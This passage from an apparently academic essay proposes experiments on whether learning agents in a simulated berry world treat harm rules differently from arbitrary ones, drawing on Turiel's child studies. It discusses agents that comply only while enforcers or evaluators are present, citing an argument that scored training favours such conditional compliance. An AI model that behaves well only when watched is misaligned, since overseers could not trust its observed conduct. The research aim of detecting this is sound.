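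The baseline agents should encounter a harmless berry of the same colour, even when the score is for the harm rule. Baseline agents that cared about victims would avoid a harmful berry without ever having had a rule, so subtracting their avoidance would remove the effect the experimenter is looking for. The experimenter should also test them separately with the harmful berry, to see whether the rule added anything to concern for victims.

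*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes a related measure for people: how intrinsically someone is motivated by a norm shows in how little their compliance depends on outside reward. But it also observes that people who sincerely endorse a ritual find complying with it rewarding in itself. A high score on one rule is therefore not enough. The telling figure is D, the score for the harm rule minus the score for the arbitrary rule. The following data are invented, with a baseline of 0.10 throughout:

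| Invented population | Harm rule: on, off | S for harm rule | Arbitrary rule: on, off | S for arbitrary rule | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.90, 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.90, 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Concerned for victims | 0.94, 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90, 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Ruled by habit | 0.90, 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The habit-bound population scores highest on the harm rule, so an experimenter who tested only harmful acts would rank it the most moral of the three. However, its D value is close to that of the selfish population.

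The score is unstable when agents barely obeyed the rule to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero. The experimenter should leave out rules that the agents never properly learned, and calculate one score per population, not one per agent. Köster and colleagues did their statistics by population because agents that train together affect one another and are not independent data points.

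Young children's answers are not much help in deciding how large D should be. In *No Fair!*, four-year-olds said the act would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it in 70 percent of their answers about moral violations and 64 percent of their answers about conventional ones, a difference that was not reliable. A sample of agents with a small D may therefore resemble some samples of four-year-olds, but it would not show the distinction Turiel described.

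### Frozen agents in an empty room

Köster and colleagues have already run something like the removal test, though for a different purpose. They copied each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and placed the copy in a small, otherwise empty room with one of the following: the poisonous berry, the harmless berry that the extra rule prohibited, one of four ordinary berries, or a marked agent. A trial ended when the agent ate the berry or zapped the other agent, or after 30 steps. They ran each test 20 times and interpreted a longer delay as a sign that the agent was less inclined to act. The agents did not learn during these trials, so this was a frozen test.

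Agents trained with a rule against the poison avoided it in the empty room, while agents trained without rules did not. Agents from populations with the extra rule avoided the poison more strongly and zapped the marked agent sooner. With the poison rule alone, populations whose agents were quick to zap early in training were less inclined to eat the poison later (r = −0.86). With both rules, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.46). The same pattern had appeared in the full berry world.

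Agents trained with the extra rule also avoided the harmless forbidden berry when nobody in the room could punish them, even though by the formula eating it was worth 4 points and waiting was worth nothing. Their rewards included no concern for others. An experimenter who took avoidance without enforcers as the mark of a moral rule would wrongly conclude that these agents had a moral objection to eating the berry.

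Habit is the most likely explanation. During training, eating that colour often led to a loss of 35 points, so the network learned to turn away from it, and it still does so now that its weights are frozen. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, describe similar behaviour in pedestrians who keep to the right on an empty street in the middle of the night. They say this may be a sign that keeping right has become a social norm, but they also explain that repetition gradually detaches a habit from its original goal. A passer-by could not tell whether the pedestrians were acting from a norm or from habit.

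Alternatively, the agents may still have expected punishment. Their training world was 33 cells long and they could see only seven cells in each direction, so enforcers were often out of sight. An agent also stayed marked until another agent hit it. Eating alone could therefore still lead to punishment later, and even a perfectly calculating selfish agent might have refused the food. The removal test would be fairer if marks faded after a few steps and agents had learned from spare rules that a sealed room keeps enforcers out.

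General caution is another possibility. Li and colleagues trained simple reward-learning agents from scratch in NormGym, and one type had a task success rate of only 10.7 percent. When the researchers removed the penalties for breaking the rule and for collisions, the rate rose to 100 percent. Penalties can evidently suppress much more than the forbidden act. The ordinary berries in Köster and colleagues' tests guard against this, because an agent that had become timid would avoid them as well. (NormGym also has a frozen test, in which language models act on a fixed belief about the rule, but the rule stays in force.)

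*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training by scored behaviour favours compliance that lasts only as long as somebody is evaluating it. Köster and colleagues' agents complied even when no enforcers were present, but they had never had the chance to learn when violations were safe. If some of their training had taken place in recognisably unpoliced areas, they would probably have learned to eat the berry there. Persistence in a frozen test depends heavily on which situations the agent had reason to distinguish during training.

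### Learning that punishment has ended

A relearning test avoids part of this problem. The agents continue training after enforcement stops, and the experimenter records how much they avoid each berry once their behaviour has settled. A selfish agent that happens to eat a forbidden berry now gains 4 points instead of the loss it expected, so the training algorithm makes eating more likely. It should eventually break both rules, while an agent with enough concern for victims should break only the arbitrary one.

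This works only if the agent tries the berry. As *The road not taken* points out, people learn the consequences of an action only by taking it, so a mistaken bad impression can last indefinitely. A rodent experiment described in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* shows how long avoidance may continue after the punishment stops. The animals first learned that a shock followed about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then let them escape by jumping a barrier, and switched off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. It took about 270 trials before they stayed past the time when the shock used to arrive. An experiment that ended after 100 trials would have shown steady avoidance with no punishment behind it.

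*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses a standard model of trial-and-error learning with two settings. The learning rate sets how far each outcome moves the learner's estimate of an option's value, and the inverse temperature, β, determines how strictly the learner picks the option it currently values more. When either is high, a few bad outcomes can leave the learner stuck choosing the safe option, which is called the hot stove effect.

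Suppose such a learner values the arbitrary berry at −13.5, its worth when half of all violations are punished, and each taste moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new outcome. The learner chooses between eating and leaving the berry, and leaving is worth 0. After punishment ends, it needs 15 tastes before its estimate rises above zero. If β is 0.3, it takes the first taste after about 58 encounters on average, and all 15 after about 180. If β is 1, the first taste alone takes about 730,000 encounters. Both learners are equally selfish, but in any experiment of ordinary length the second would seem to obey the rule even without enforcement.

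The delay can also create a false distinction between the rules. Take a learner with a β of 0.3 and a w of 0.1, too low to deter an unpunished harm of 20 points. It starts with a lower estimate for the harmful berry (−15.5) and gains less from each taste (2 points instead of 4), so that estimate takes about 325 encounters to rise above zero, compared with 180 for the harmless berry. Between those two points, the learner seems to have dropped the arbitrary rule and kept the moral one, but afterwards it will eat both berries more often than not. The experimenter should therefore compare the rules only after both curves have levelled off.

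Plentiful food makes the problem worse because an agent loses little by staying away. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* reports that avoidance was hard to extinguish when people only had to click a button to prevent an electric shock. Walking around one berry among many takes about as little effort.

Continued learning can also change behaviour for other reasons. Vinitsky and colleagues found this risk when they let their agents' classifiers, which predict what the group will punish, keep learning throughout training. Free-riding disappeared early. If punishment did not fade as quickly, some agents still zapped cooperative ones by accident, and the classifiers could learn from these cases to classify cooperation as punishable, even though the rule had not changed. A relearning test therefore needs a comparison population that continues training for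 just as long with enforcement intact.

### Forced exposure and devaluation

The most direct remedy is to make sure the agent learns that the enforcers are gone. Therapists do something similar when they expose anxious patients to what they avoid. According to *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, fear and avoidance more often persist after such training when the animal remains free to avoid, because it has fewer chances to learn that the threat is gone.

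In the berry world, the experimenter could put the forbidden berry in a narrow corridor that the agent has to pass through to reach other food. Overriding the agent's choice and making it eat the berry might not work, because Köster and colleagues' training algorithm weights each experience by how likely the agent's current policy is to produce it. A forced action that the policy almost never chooses may therefore have very little effect on what the agent learns.

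After, say, 50 forced meals under each rule, the agent would return to the open field. In the simple model, that is more than enough for a selfish learner to discover that both berries are now worth 4 points. A learner with a w of 0.3 would discover this about the harmless berry, but each harmful meal is worth −2 to it, so its estimate for the harmful berry would rise from −19.5 towards −2 and never become positive. If it still avoided the harmful berry more often than the harmless one, ignorance could no longer explain why.

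However, forced exposure may not break a habit. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* also describes animals that keep avoiding after their fear has faded, perhaps because the response has become automatic. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) defines a goal-directed action as one chosen for its expected outcome, and a habitual action as one triggered by a cue, whatever the outcome is now worth. Psychologists distinguish the two with a separate test called outcome devaluation. In the classic version, a rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats until it is full. It was pressing for the food if it now stops, and out of habit if it continues.

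For avoidance, the punishment is the outcome to devalue. After training under both rules, the agents would spend time in a room without berries, where a zap deducts no points instead of 35. They would then return to the berries for a frozen test with the enforcers still firing. An agent that avoided the harmless berry because it predicted a painful zap should now eat it. An agent acting from habit should still avoid both berries, and one that cares about victims should avoid only the harmful one. This order follows the experiments described in *Predictive representations* (2024), which have a learning phase, a relearning phase and a test.

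We would probably learn little from running this test on Köster and colleagues' agents. *Predictive representations* describes a common theory that goal-directed behaviour comes from "model-based" learning, in which the learner represents what its actions lead to, and habit from "model-free" learning, which stores only how good each action has turned out to be. The berry agents are model-free. They could learn in the empty room that zaps no longer hurt, but they wouldn't infer from this that forbidden berries are now safe, so they would look habitual under every rule, including the harm rule. Devaluation is informative for agents that plan ahead, but forced exposure followed by a long relearning test is the better control for agents that don't.

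### Whether practice makes a rule unconditional

So far habit has been a confound that makes an arbitrary rule look moral. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes that something close to habit is the reason moral rules feel unconditional. The researchers distinguish explicit norms, which people can state in words and have to call to mind, from implicit norms, which guide behaviour automatically. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit. They call this consolidation, after the process by which the brain moves recent memories into long-term storage.

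Their example closely resembles the removal test. People may at first obey a new law only when somebody could enforce it, and go back to their old habits when alone. After enough repetition, they obey it when alone too. The theory also holds that implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict in private. Because the most consolidated moral norms keep overriding the others, people come to experience them as unconditional. On this account, a norm can feel unconditional without belonging to a separate moral kind.

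Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) write in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection." If they are right, whether people keep following a rule without enforcers should depend on how much they have practised it, not on whether it protects anyone.

The evidence on repetition is mixed. *Predictive representations* reports that rats often become habitual after extensive training. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* cites an experiment in which people who had played under effective sanctions cooperated more in later interactions outside that system than people who had played without any. But *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* cites five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people by training them far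 longer than they needed. A laboratory task is very short compared with a childhood, so these failures are only weak evidence against consolidation, but they do show that repetition doesn't automatically make people's behaviour independent of its goals.

Turiel's examples are also hard for the theory to explain. Most children wear ordinary clothes to school every day, and few rules can give them more practice, yet the typical child accepts pajamas as soon as the teacher permits them. Leibo and colleagues could reply that children see more frequent and severe disapproval of hitting than of odd clothes, and that this disapproval is what consolidates. That is hard to test with children because nobody controls how often they encounter each rule.

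With agents, the experimenter can vary practice and harm independently. Some populations would meet the harm rule ten times as often as the arbitrary rule, and others the reverse. After enforcement ends, the two explanations predict different scores:

| Rule | Practice | If practice decides | If concern for victims decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rule | Little | Low | High |
| Harm rule | Much | High | High |
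| Arbitrary rule | Little | Low | Low |
| Arbitrary rule | Much | High | Low |

The informative comparison is between a little-practised harm rule and a much-practised arbitrary rule. If the arbitrary rule survived better, and D disappeared whenever practice was equal, the result would favour consolidation. If the harm rule survived better despite less practice, and continued to do so after forced exposure, practice could not fully explain the result. If both practice and the type of rule mattered, D would stay above zero at equal practice while both scores rose with repetition. All the agents would have to obey both rules about equally well before the test. Otherwise the less practised rule might fail because they had never learned it.

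A result from berry agents would bear on the theory only indirectly, because Leibo and colleagues model people as something like language models that have already absorbed a culture, and explicitly not as blank learners driven by reward. A closer test would use language models, with an arbitrary rule written into the instructions of one group and trained into the weights of another. The theory predicts that the second group would be more likely to keep following the rule after the authority withdrew it. But language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing that condemns harm, so no experimenter could give them a harm rule they had little practice with. The berry agents avoid this problem because they start with random weights and learn everything about both rules from the experiment.

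## Generality tested by moving agents between groups with different conventions

Turiel's interviewer also asks whether an act would be wrong at another school or in a foreign country. The typical child says hitting would be wrong there too, but wearing pajamas could be fine. (Adults are less consistent about harm done long ago or far away.) An agent without language cannot imagine a foreign country, but an experimenter can train it in one group and then move it to another. If the agent treats the two kinds of rule as the typical child does, it should keep its harm rule after the move and replace its arbitrary rule with the local one.

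### Three groups with different rules

The design needs at least three groups, each with its own marking scheme, in a version of Köster and colleagues' berry world. All four kinds of berry give the eater 4 points. Purple, orange and white berries are harmless, but eating a black berry takes 20 points from the nearest other agent.

| Berry | Home group | Reversed group | Tolerant group |
|---|---|---|---|
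| Purple (harmless) | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Orange (harmless) | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| White (harmless) | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Black (harms another agent) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The home and reversed groups have opposite conventions about purple and orange. The tolerant group has a rule about white berries because, without active enforcers, moving an agent there would only repeat the test of removing the enforcers. The locals in this group should be selfish agents, which will eat black berries freely because nobody punishes them.

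The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Train each group until its members obey its rules.
2. During training, let some home agents visit other groups whose rules about further, spare colours differ. All the members of a group wear the same badge, so the visitors can learn that rules change with the badge.
3. Copy a home agent's network, stop its learning and put the copy among berries in one of the other groups, with the local badge in view. Record its first choice, before it has seen anyone eat or punish. Repeat with fresh copies, since each copy has only one first choice.
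4. Put another copy in the same group with its learning switched on. Count its encounters with each berry until its choices stop changing.
5. Let the newcomer watch one local eat a black berry next to another local, and record whether it fires at the eater.

The experimenter could also let the groups' conventions arise by accident, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' berry-planting experiments, but would have to train many populations to find two with opposite rules. The planting rules in those experiments are not purely arbitrary, either.

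A tolerant group, with no rule about purple, cannot replace the reversed group. Where food is plentiful, a newcomer to the tolerant group loses almost nothing by continuing to avoid purple, so it may persist only because it has no reason to change. In the reversed group, it is punished for its old habit of eating orange. This teaches it only to stop eating orange, not to start eating purple, so the two berries should grow in pairs with no other food nearby. For the harm rule, the fair comparison is between black and purple in the tolerant group, where neither is punished. Comparing black there with purple in the reversed group would be unfair, because the newcomer would be under more pressure to drop the arbitrary rule than the harm rule.

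### First acts and later adjustment

A newcomer that has not yet seen anyone follow or break the local rules cannot know that the reversed group allows purple, so it should treat purple like any unfamiliar colour. If its visits have taught it that a group forbids about one colour in ten and punishes half of all violations, the chance that eating a given berry will bring punishment is 0.05. A purple berry is then worth 4 − 35 × 0.05 = 2.25 points, so the newcomer should eat it. A newcomer with an other-regarding weight of 0.3 should still refuse the black berry, which is worth 2.25 − 6 = −3.75 points to it, but a selfish newcomer should eat both.

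This prediction depends on the rules of the groups the agent has visited. If every group punished harmful acts, even a selfish newcomer would expect a 50 percent chance of punishment for eating a black berry. The berry would be worth −13.5 to it, so it would at first act just like an agent that cares about victims. Children may also have learned that groups tend to forbid harm, since they probably know of few places where people may hit each other. With agents, the experimenter can remove this regularity by making the groups they visit equally likely to forbid harmful and harmless acts.

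The two newcomers should also differ in how they adjust later. Once the selfish one discovers that nobody in the tolerant group punishes it for eating black, it should keep eating it, while the other should still refuse. The experimenter can reuse the score for authority independence, replacing avoidance without enforcement with avoidance in the new group. The experimenter should compare the rules only after behaviour has settled, as in a relearning test after enforcement ends.

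| Measure | Arbitrary rule: purple in the reversed group | Harm rule: black in the tolerant group | Agents that would break the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | Eats purple about as readily as an unfamiliar colour | Refuses black | One ruled by habit refuses both |
| Settled behaviour | Eats purple and avoids orange | Still refuses black | A selfish one eats both |
| Response to locals who eat the berry | Does nothing | Punishes them, if punishing is cheap | One attached to all its home rules punishes both |

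### Punishing harm that the locals tolerate

In the original berry world, the newcomer would almost never punish a local for eating black berries, because the tolerant group's scheme does not mark agents for it. When an agent fires at an unmarked agent, the shooter loses 20 and the target loses 35. If the shooter gives the target's loss a weight of 0.3, the shot is worth −20 − 0.3 × 35 = −30.5 to it.

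Punishing can still benefit the agent if it prevents enough later harm. Each prevented harm is worth 6 points to this agent (0.3 × 20), provided the offender finds other food, so one hit would have to prevent at least six harms. If the shooter lost only 1 point and the target 5, the agent's total loss would be 2.5 points (1 + 0.3 × 5), and preventing a single harm would be enough. The newcomer would also have to have learned that punishment deters, so it needs some experience in its home group of punishment deterring unmarked offenders.

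The newcomer might also fire to protect itself, since it could be the next victim. A barrier that shields the newcomer from harm but lets its beam through would rule this out. The experimenter should record how often the newcomer fires at locals who eat purple. An agent that punishes them too is enforcing all its home rules, not just the one against harm.

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents would instead punish to earn the bonus for agreeing with their classifier. If the classifier stopped learning before the move, the newcomer would keep getting the bonus for punishing black-eaters in the tolerant group, but also for punishing purple-eaters in the reversed group. If the classifier kept learning from local sanctions, which the researchers suggest could help agents adapt to local customs such as a city's driving patterns, the newcomer would come to tolerate both. Neither version would reproduce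 the typical child's answers.

### Whether the newcomer knows it has moved

If a newcomer cannot tell that it has changed groups, its carrying on as before is not evidence that it treats a rule as general. The badges are meant to let agents tell the groups apart, but the experimenter needs to check that the agents use them. An agent that has learned that green berries are forbidden under one badge and allowed under another should change its behaviour when the badge changes. Agents that fail this check should be left out of the analysis.

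New surroundings can also make an agent lose a rule. In NormGym, Li and colleagues trained a separate agent for each rule, from scratch and for a million steps, in a simulated café. The better of two designs completed its task without a violation in 12.7 percent of tests in the café, but in only 2.0 percent of tests in other buildings with the same rule. A berry agent that starts eating purple berries in the reversed group may also have failed to recognise a familiar situation. To detect this, the experimenter should also test home agents in new scenery among locals who wear the home badge, where the agents should keep both rules.

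The test should also return agents to their original group. An agent that avoids purple again as soon as it returns had adjusted to the reversed group, whereas one that has to relearn the rule through punishment had forgotten it.

The locals may learn from the newcomer instead. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* notes that when a primate joins a new group, the residents may learn skills from it. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated a population in which a few agents never gave up a minority convention and moved around by swapping places with their neighbours. The other agents copied whichever convention was more common around them. In many versions of the simulation, everyone eventually adopted the minority convention. The paper also cites estimates that 20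 to 30 percent of a group must be committed to a new convention to overturn the old one. In an episode with eight berry agents, one newcomer is 12.5 percent of the group and two are 25 percent. The experimenter should therefore move one agent at a time and stop the locals from learning.

### Newcomers that learn local rules

Several researchers have studied newcomers to a group, though not with Turiel's question in mind. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put a learner among three experienced agents who picked apples and kept a river clean, in an environment without sanctions. The learner considered 68 possible rules. After each step, it raised the probability of rules that made the others' actions more likely and lowered the probability of the rest.

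The learner picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn by trial and error may need millions. But it also came to believe in many rules that nobody was following. When the experienced agents followed five rules, the learner ended up confident of 83 percent of them on average, but these made up only 32 percent of all the rules it was confident of. Some of the false rules were looser or stricter versions of real ones.

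The experienced agents in this study would be poor newcomers to another group because they would never drop their home rules, even the arbitrary ones. They start with a probability of 1 for each rule, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can lower a probability of 1.

In NormGym, newcomers have 200 steps to work out the hidden rule before the frozen test. The shortest route to the goal in that test always breaks the rule, so a newcomer cannot comply by luck. Claude Opus 5 completed 51.3 percent of tests without a violation in unfamiliar buildings, almost as high a rate as in the familiar café. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the café was 44.0 percent, but it rose to 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was finding out the rule rather than obeying it.

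*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small language model could pick up a group's conventions through conversation. The model joined two others that were debating exam questions. The other two followed one of 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a check mark or starting each message with the invented word "gramblix". If the newcomer's message broke the rule, they answered only "No response." The newcomer largely failed to pick up the rules when it had only a memory of past debates. It did better with a separate module that edited its messages to fit the community's, though results varied greatly from rule to rule.

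Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the real rule, the more quirks it tended to copy. In one case the rule was to include a lightning symbol, but the module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The researchers next made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and adding quirks such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, by more than half for the model that had done best. Wynn and colleagues infer that the modules went on copying, whereas children copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

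Li and colleagues got a more favourable result with a similar test. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and made all the other agents share an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing. The results could differ because this test was easier. The model had already mastered the rules, and NormGym marks the violator at once, while "No response." gives little idea of what went wrong.

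The berry experiment should also include quirks, such as a few locals in the reversed group avoiding yellow berries for no reason. If the newcomer starts avoiding yellow berries as well, it may also have picked up the orange rule by imitation. Imitation cannot explain a refusal to eat black berries in the tolerant group, because the locals there eat them.

Wild animals also adapt to new groups without language. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned* describes a field study in which male vervet monkeys that joined a new group gave up their old food preference for the local majority's. Two experiments with chimpanzees found no such conformity.

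All these studies measure adaptation to local norms, which is only half of the generality test. *Reading the Room*, like NormGym, uses only arbitrary rules, and no newcomer in these studies brings a harm rule from its home group. A newcomer that adopted every local rule would get a perfect score in NormGym, but it would start eating black berries in the tolerant group.

### Three-year-olds and a foreign puppet

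Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012), in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation*, tested both halves by observing children's behaviour instead of interviewing them. They gave each of 64 three-year-olds a bracelet and told them they were "Daxos". Each child then watched a puppet that was either a fellow Daxo called Max or a stranger called Henri, who had a French accent, a different bracelet and another group name.

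In the game tasks, an adult showed the child how to do something, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction cup. The puppet then did it another way, by tilting the board. In the moral tasks, the adult made something and the puppet destroyed it, for example by popping a balloon on which the adult had drawn a flower. The adult was facing away at the time, so only the child could object. The researchers counted the number of tasks, out of four, in which the child protested.

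| Tasks | Protests against Max | Protests against Henri | Children who protested at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.81 | 0.56 | 13 of 16 against Max, 6 of 16 against Henri |
| Moral | 1.81 | 1.75 | 11 of 16 against each |

The children enforced the game rules mainly on their own group, but they objected to destruction whoever did it. A follow-up with 32 children repeated the game tasks without the foreign accent or the phrase "We do it like this!", which might have seemed to exclude Henri. The difference remained (2.06 protests versus 0.75). *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites a related experiment in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a conventional one.

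The evidence that children treat moral violations by the two groups equally is weaker than it looks in the table. With 16 children in each condition and widely varying scores, the moral results are compatible with a true difference of up to about 1.26 protests, as large as the difference in the game tasks. The two differences also do not differ significantly from each other at the usual threshold (t is about 1.7, calculated from the published means and standard deviations). Schmidt and colleagues also mention interview studies in which six- and seven-year-olds did not tolerate breaches of convention even by members of other groups.

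The experiment also reverses the roles in the berry design, since the child stayed at home and judged a visitor, while the berry agent is the visitor and judges the locals. The victim was always the adult from the child's own group, and Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether children would protest as readily for a victim from another group. A newcomer to the tolerant group faces that case, because both the offender and the victim are strangers.

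### When the same act does no harm

The main objection to the test is that a harm rule may generalise only because the harmful act has the same effect in every group. A black berry takes 20 points from somebody wherever an agent eats it, while the consequences of eating a purple berry depend on the local enforcers. What a newcomer has learned about black berries therefore remains true after the move.

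This problem appeared in Schmidt and colleagues' warm-up tasks, where the puppet tried to work a music box by pressing on the lid instead of turning the crank. Children corrected Max and Henri equally often, about half the time. They presumably did not think it immoral to press the lid, but the box works the same way for everyone. Similarly, a selfish agent that had learned to avoid a poisonous berry at home would have good reason to avoid it elsewhere. The design therefore also needs the prudential rule from the matched set of acts.

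However, constant physics is not enough to make a selfish agent keep a harm rule, because the victim's loss does not affect its reward. If a newcomer still refuses black berries after plenty of experience of eating them unpunished, it must either give some weight to the victim or have an aversion to the berry itself. A group in which black berries hurt nobody would separate these explanations. The values for each kind of agent are:

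| Group | Does eating black harm anyone? | Chance of punishment | Value to a selfish agent | Value with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Yes | 0.5 | −13.5 | −19.5 |
| Tolerant | Yes | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Harmless and allowed | No | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless but forbidden | No | 0.5 | −13.5 | −13.5 |

An agent that cares about victims should refuse the black berry in the tolerant group but eat it where it is harmless and allowed. Eating it there is consistent with generality, because Turiel expected people to extend a moral judgement to anyone in similar circumstances, and the circumstances are different if nobody gets hurt. An agent that refuses the black berry in both groups is avoiding the berry itself, whether out of habit or because it learned a rule against eating it regardless of the effects.

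The newcomer has to find out that the berry is harmless. The simple learner described earlier needs 17 tastes to do this, so the experimenter may have to force the exposure. An agent that learns by watching could find out sooner, but it could also mistake a fact about its surroundings for a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner sometimes wrongly concluded that a rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it rarely got that dirty. A newcomer might similarly decide that a group forbids black berries when they are only rare there.

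The reverse case would be more convincing. Suppose eating green berries is harmless at home but takes 20 points from another agent in the new group, and neither group has a rule about it. A newcomer with a weight of 0.3 should stop eating the berries once it has learned what they do. Its home rules and local punishment could not explain this, and neither could imitation if the locals ate the berries.

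Moving an agent to another group would mostly repeat what the authority test can show. In these agents, the same weight on other agents' losses keeps a harm rule in place both after punishment ends and after a move to another group. The move adds something new only if an agent gives less weight to strangers' losses than to those of its own group. An agent that gives members of its home group a weight of 0.3 but strangers only 0.1 would pass the authority test at home. In the tolerant group, a black berry would be worth 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 2 points to this agent, so it would eat the berry. The experimenter could check for this by sending a second agent from the home group along and seeing whether the first refuses black berries only when its companion would be the victim.

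## Seriousness tested by letting agents choose the severity of punishment

Turiel's interviewer often also asks how bad an act is. In TEDS's *Scoring Moral-Conventional Task*, a marking guide from a British twin study, participants rate this from 1 to 10. An agent without language cannot give a rating, but how severely it chooses to punish an offender could show how seriously it takes the offence. Even in studies of people, though, psychologists disagree about whether punishment helps tell moral rules from conventional ones.

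### The dispute over punishment

In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues interviewed Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews in Chicago. One question they used to tell moral judgements from conventional ones was whether a person who did the act should be stopped or punished in some way. By this test, the Indian participants treated many apparently harmless acts, such as a widow eating fish, as moral offences. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reused a version of the question in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, asking about acts such as a family eating its dead dog. The only other question he used to test whether a judgement was moral was about customs in two foreign countries. Both researchers concluded that in many cultures morality covers much more than harm.

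Judith Smetana and other members of Turiel's school reject whether an act should be punished as a formal criterion, because people punish both moral and conventional violations. A school may send a pupil home for hitting or for wearing pajamas, so a "yes" may show only that a rule exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore questions whether Haidt's two questions were a fair test of Turiel's view. The objection applies less to asking how much punishment an act deserves. Yoo and Smetana's pooled studies found that these ratings differed between moral and conventional violations, though by less than the criterion judgements did.

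Seriousness may also influence the criterion judgements. *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Shoemaker, 2011) cites a 2002 conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who controlled for how serious children thought each act was. When the conventional offences seemed as serious as the moral ones, the children no longer distinguished the two in their reasons or in their answers about whether the act's wrongness depended on a rule. They tended to consider the conventional behaviour more obligatory.

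One conference paper is weak evidence against the many studies that found the distinction, and its result has at least two possible explanations. The children's other answers may have depended on seriousness all along. Or a breach of convention that seems as bad as hitting may no longer seem harmless to children, perhaps because they are thinking of the people it upsets.

### Why a fixed penalty shows nothing about seriousness

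In Köster and colleagues' experiment, the beam always takes 35 points from its target, so enforcers cannot punish one offence more heavily than another. How quickly an enforcer fires is not a good substitute for severity of punishment, because agents that had trained with the extra rule zapped marked agents sooner in the empty-room tests, probably because they had had more practice.

In many other experiments, agents also cannot choose how severe a punishment is. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), the penalty, the punisher's own loss and the chance of punishing are all fixed parameters. The learning agents in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) choose only whether to punish. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies a mechanism that either removes an offender or does nothing.

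Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups that share a renewable resource and agree on a limit for each member's harvest. Among their simple rule-based agents, an offender loses either 10 or 14 points, depending on the run, however far it exceeds the limit. Their language-model agents decide whether to punish and whom, but not how severely.

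### A fine the punisher can choose

A graded version of the berry world would let a bystander choose a fine, F, of 0 to 40 points after seeing another agent eat a berry. The bystander would lose F²/40 points, so it would lose 2.5 points for a fine of 10 and 10 points for a fine of 20. The loss has to grow faster than the fine because, if each point of the fine took the same amount from the bystander and did the same amount of good, a reward-maximising agent would choose either the maximum or nothing. The experimenter would then see only two levels of severity.

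The experimenter would also have to remove the bonus for hitting marked agents and give each forbidden berry its own mark. Victims should flash more brightly the more they lose. As in the tolerant group, a barrier should rule out self-defence.

The main measures would be how much the bystander pays per violation it could have punished, counting the times it pays nothing, and how much its fine rises for each extra point the victim loses. Whether it keeps punishing as the price rises is better evidence about its reasons. The experimenter should record the fine the bystander chose, which may differ from what the offender lost. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), for example, a leader can fine the other members of a group, but the deduction cannot exceed what a member has left, so the leader would seem lenient towards poor offenders if only deductions were recorded.

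Suppose the bystander has an other-regarding weight of 0.3 and every 10 points of fine prevent one later violation, which would cost a victim H points. Because the bystander also gives some weight to the offender's loss, the fine is worth

(F/10) × 0.3H − 0.3F − F²/40

to it. The best fine is 0.6H − 6, or nothing if that is negative. The bystander should therefore ignore a harmless act, impose a fine of 6 for a loss of 20 points and a fine of 18 for a loss of 40. These fines would cost it 0.9 and 8.1 points.

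The table compares this bystander with two selfish enforcers. The designers reward one for preventing violations of any rule, and it chooses the smallest fine that would deter a selfish eater. The other keeps 60 percent of every fine it imposes. Offenders have a 50 percent chance of punishment, except in the last row, where it is 25 percent.

| Situation | Fine chosen out of concern for victims | Fine chosen to prevent violations | Fine chosen for profit |
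|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless act | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Victim loses 20 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Victim loses 40 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| Victim loses 20, act twice as common | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| Victim loses 20, offender half as likely to be caught | 6 | 16 | 12 |

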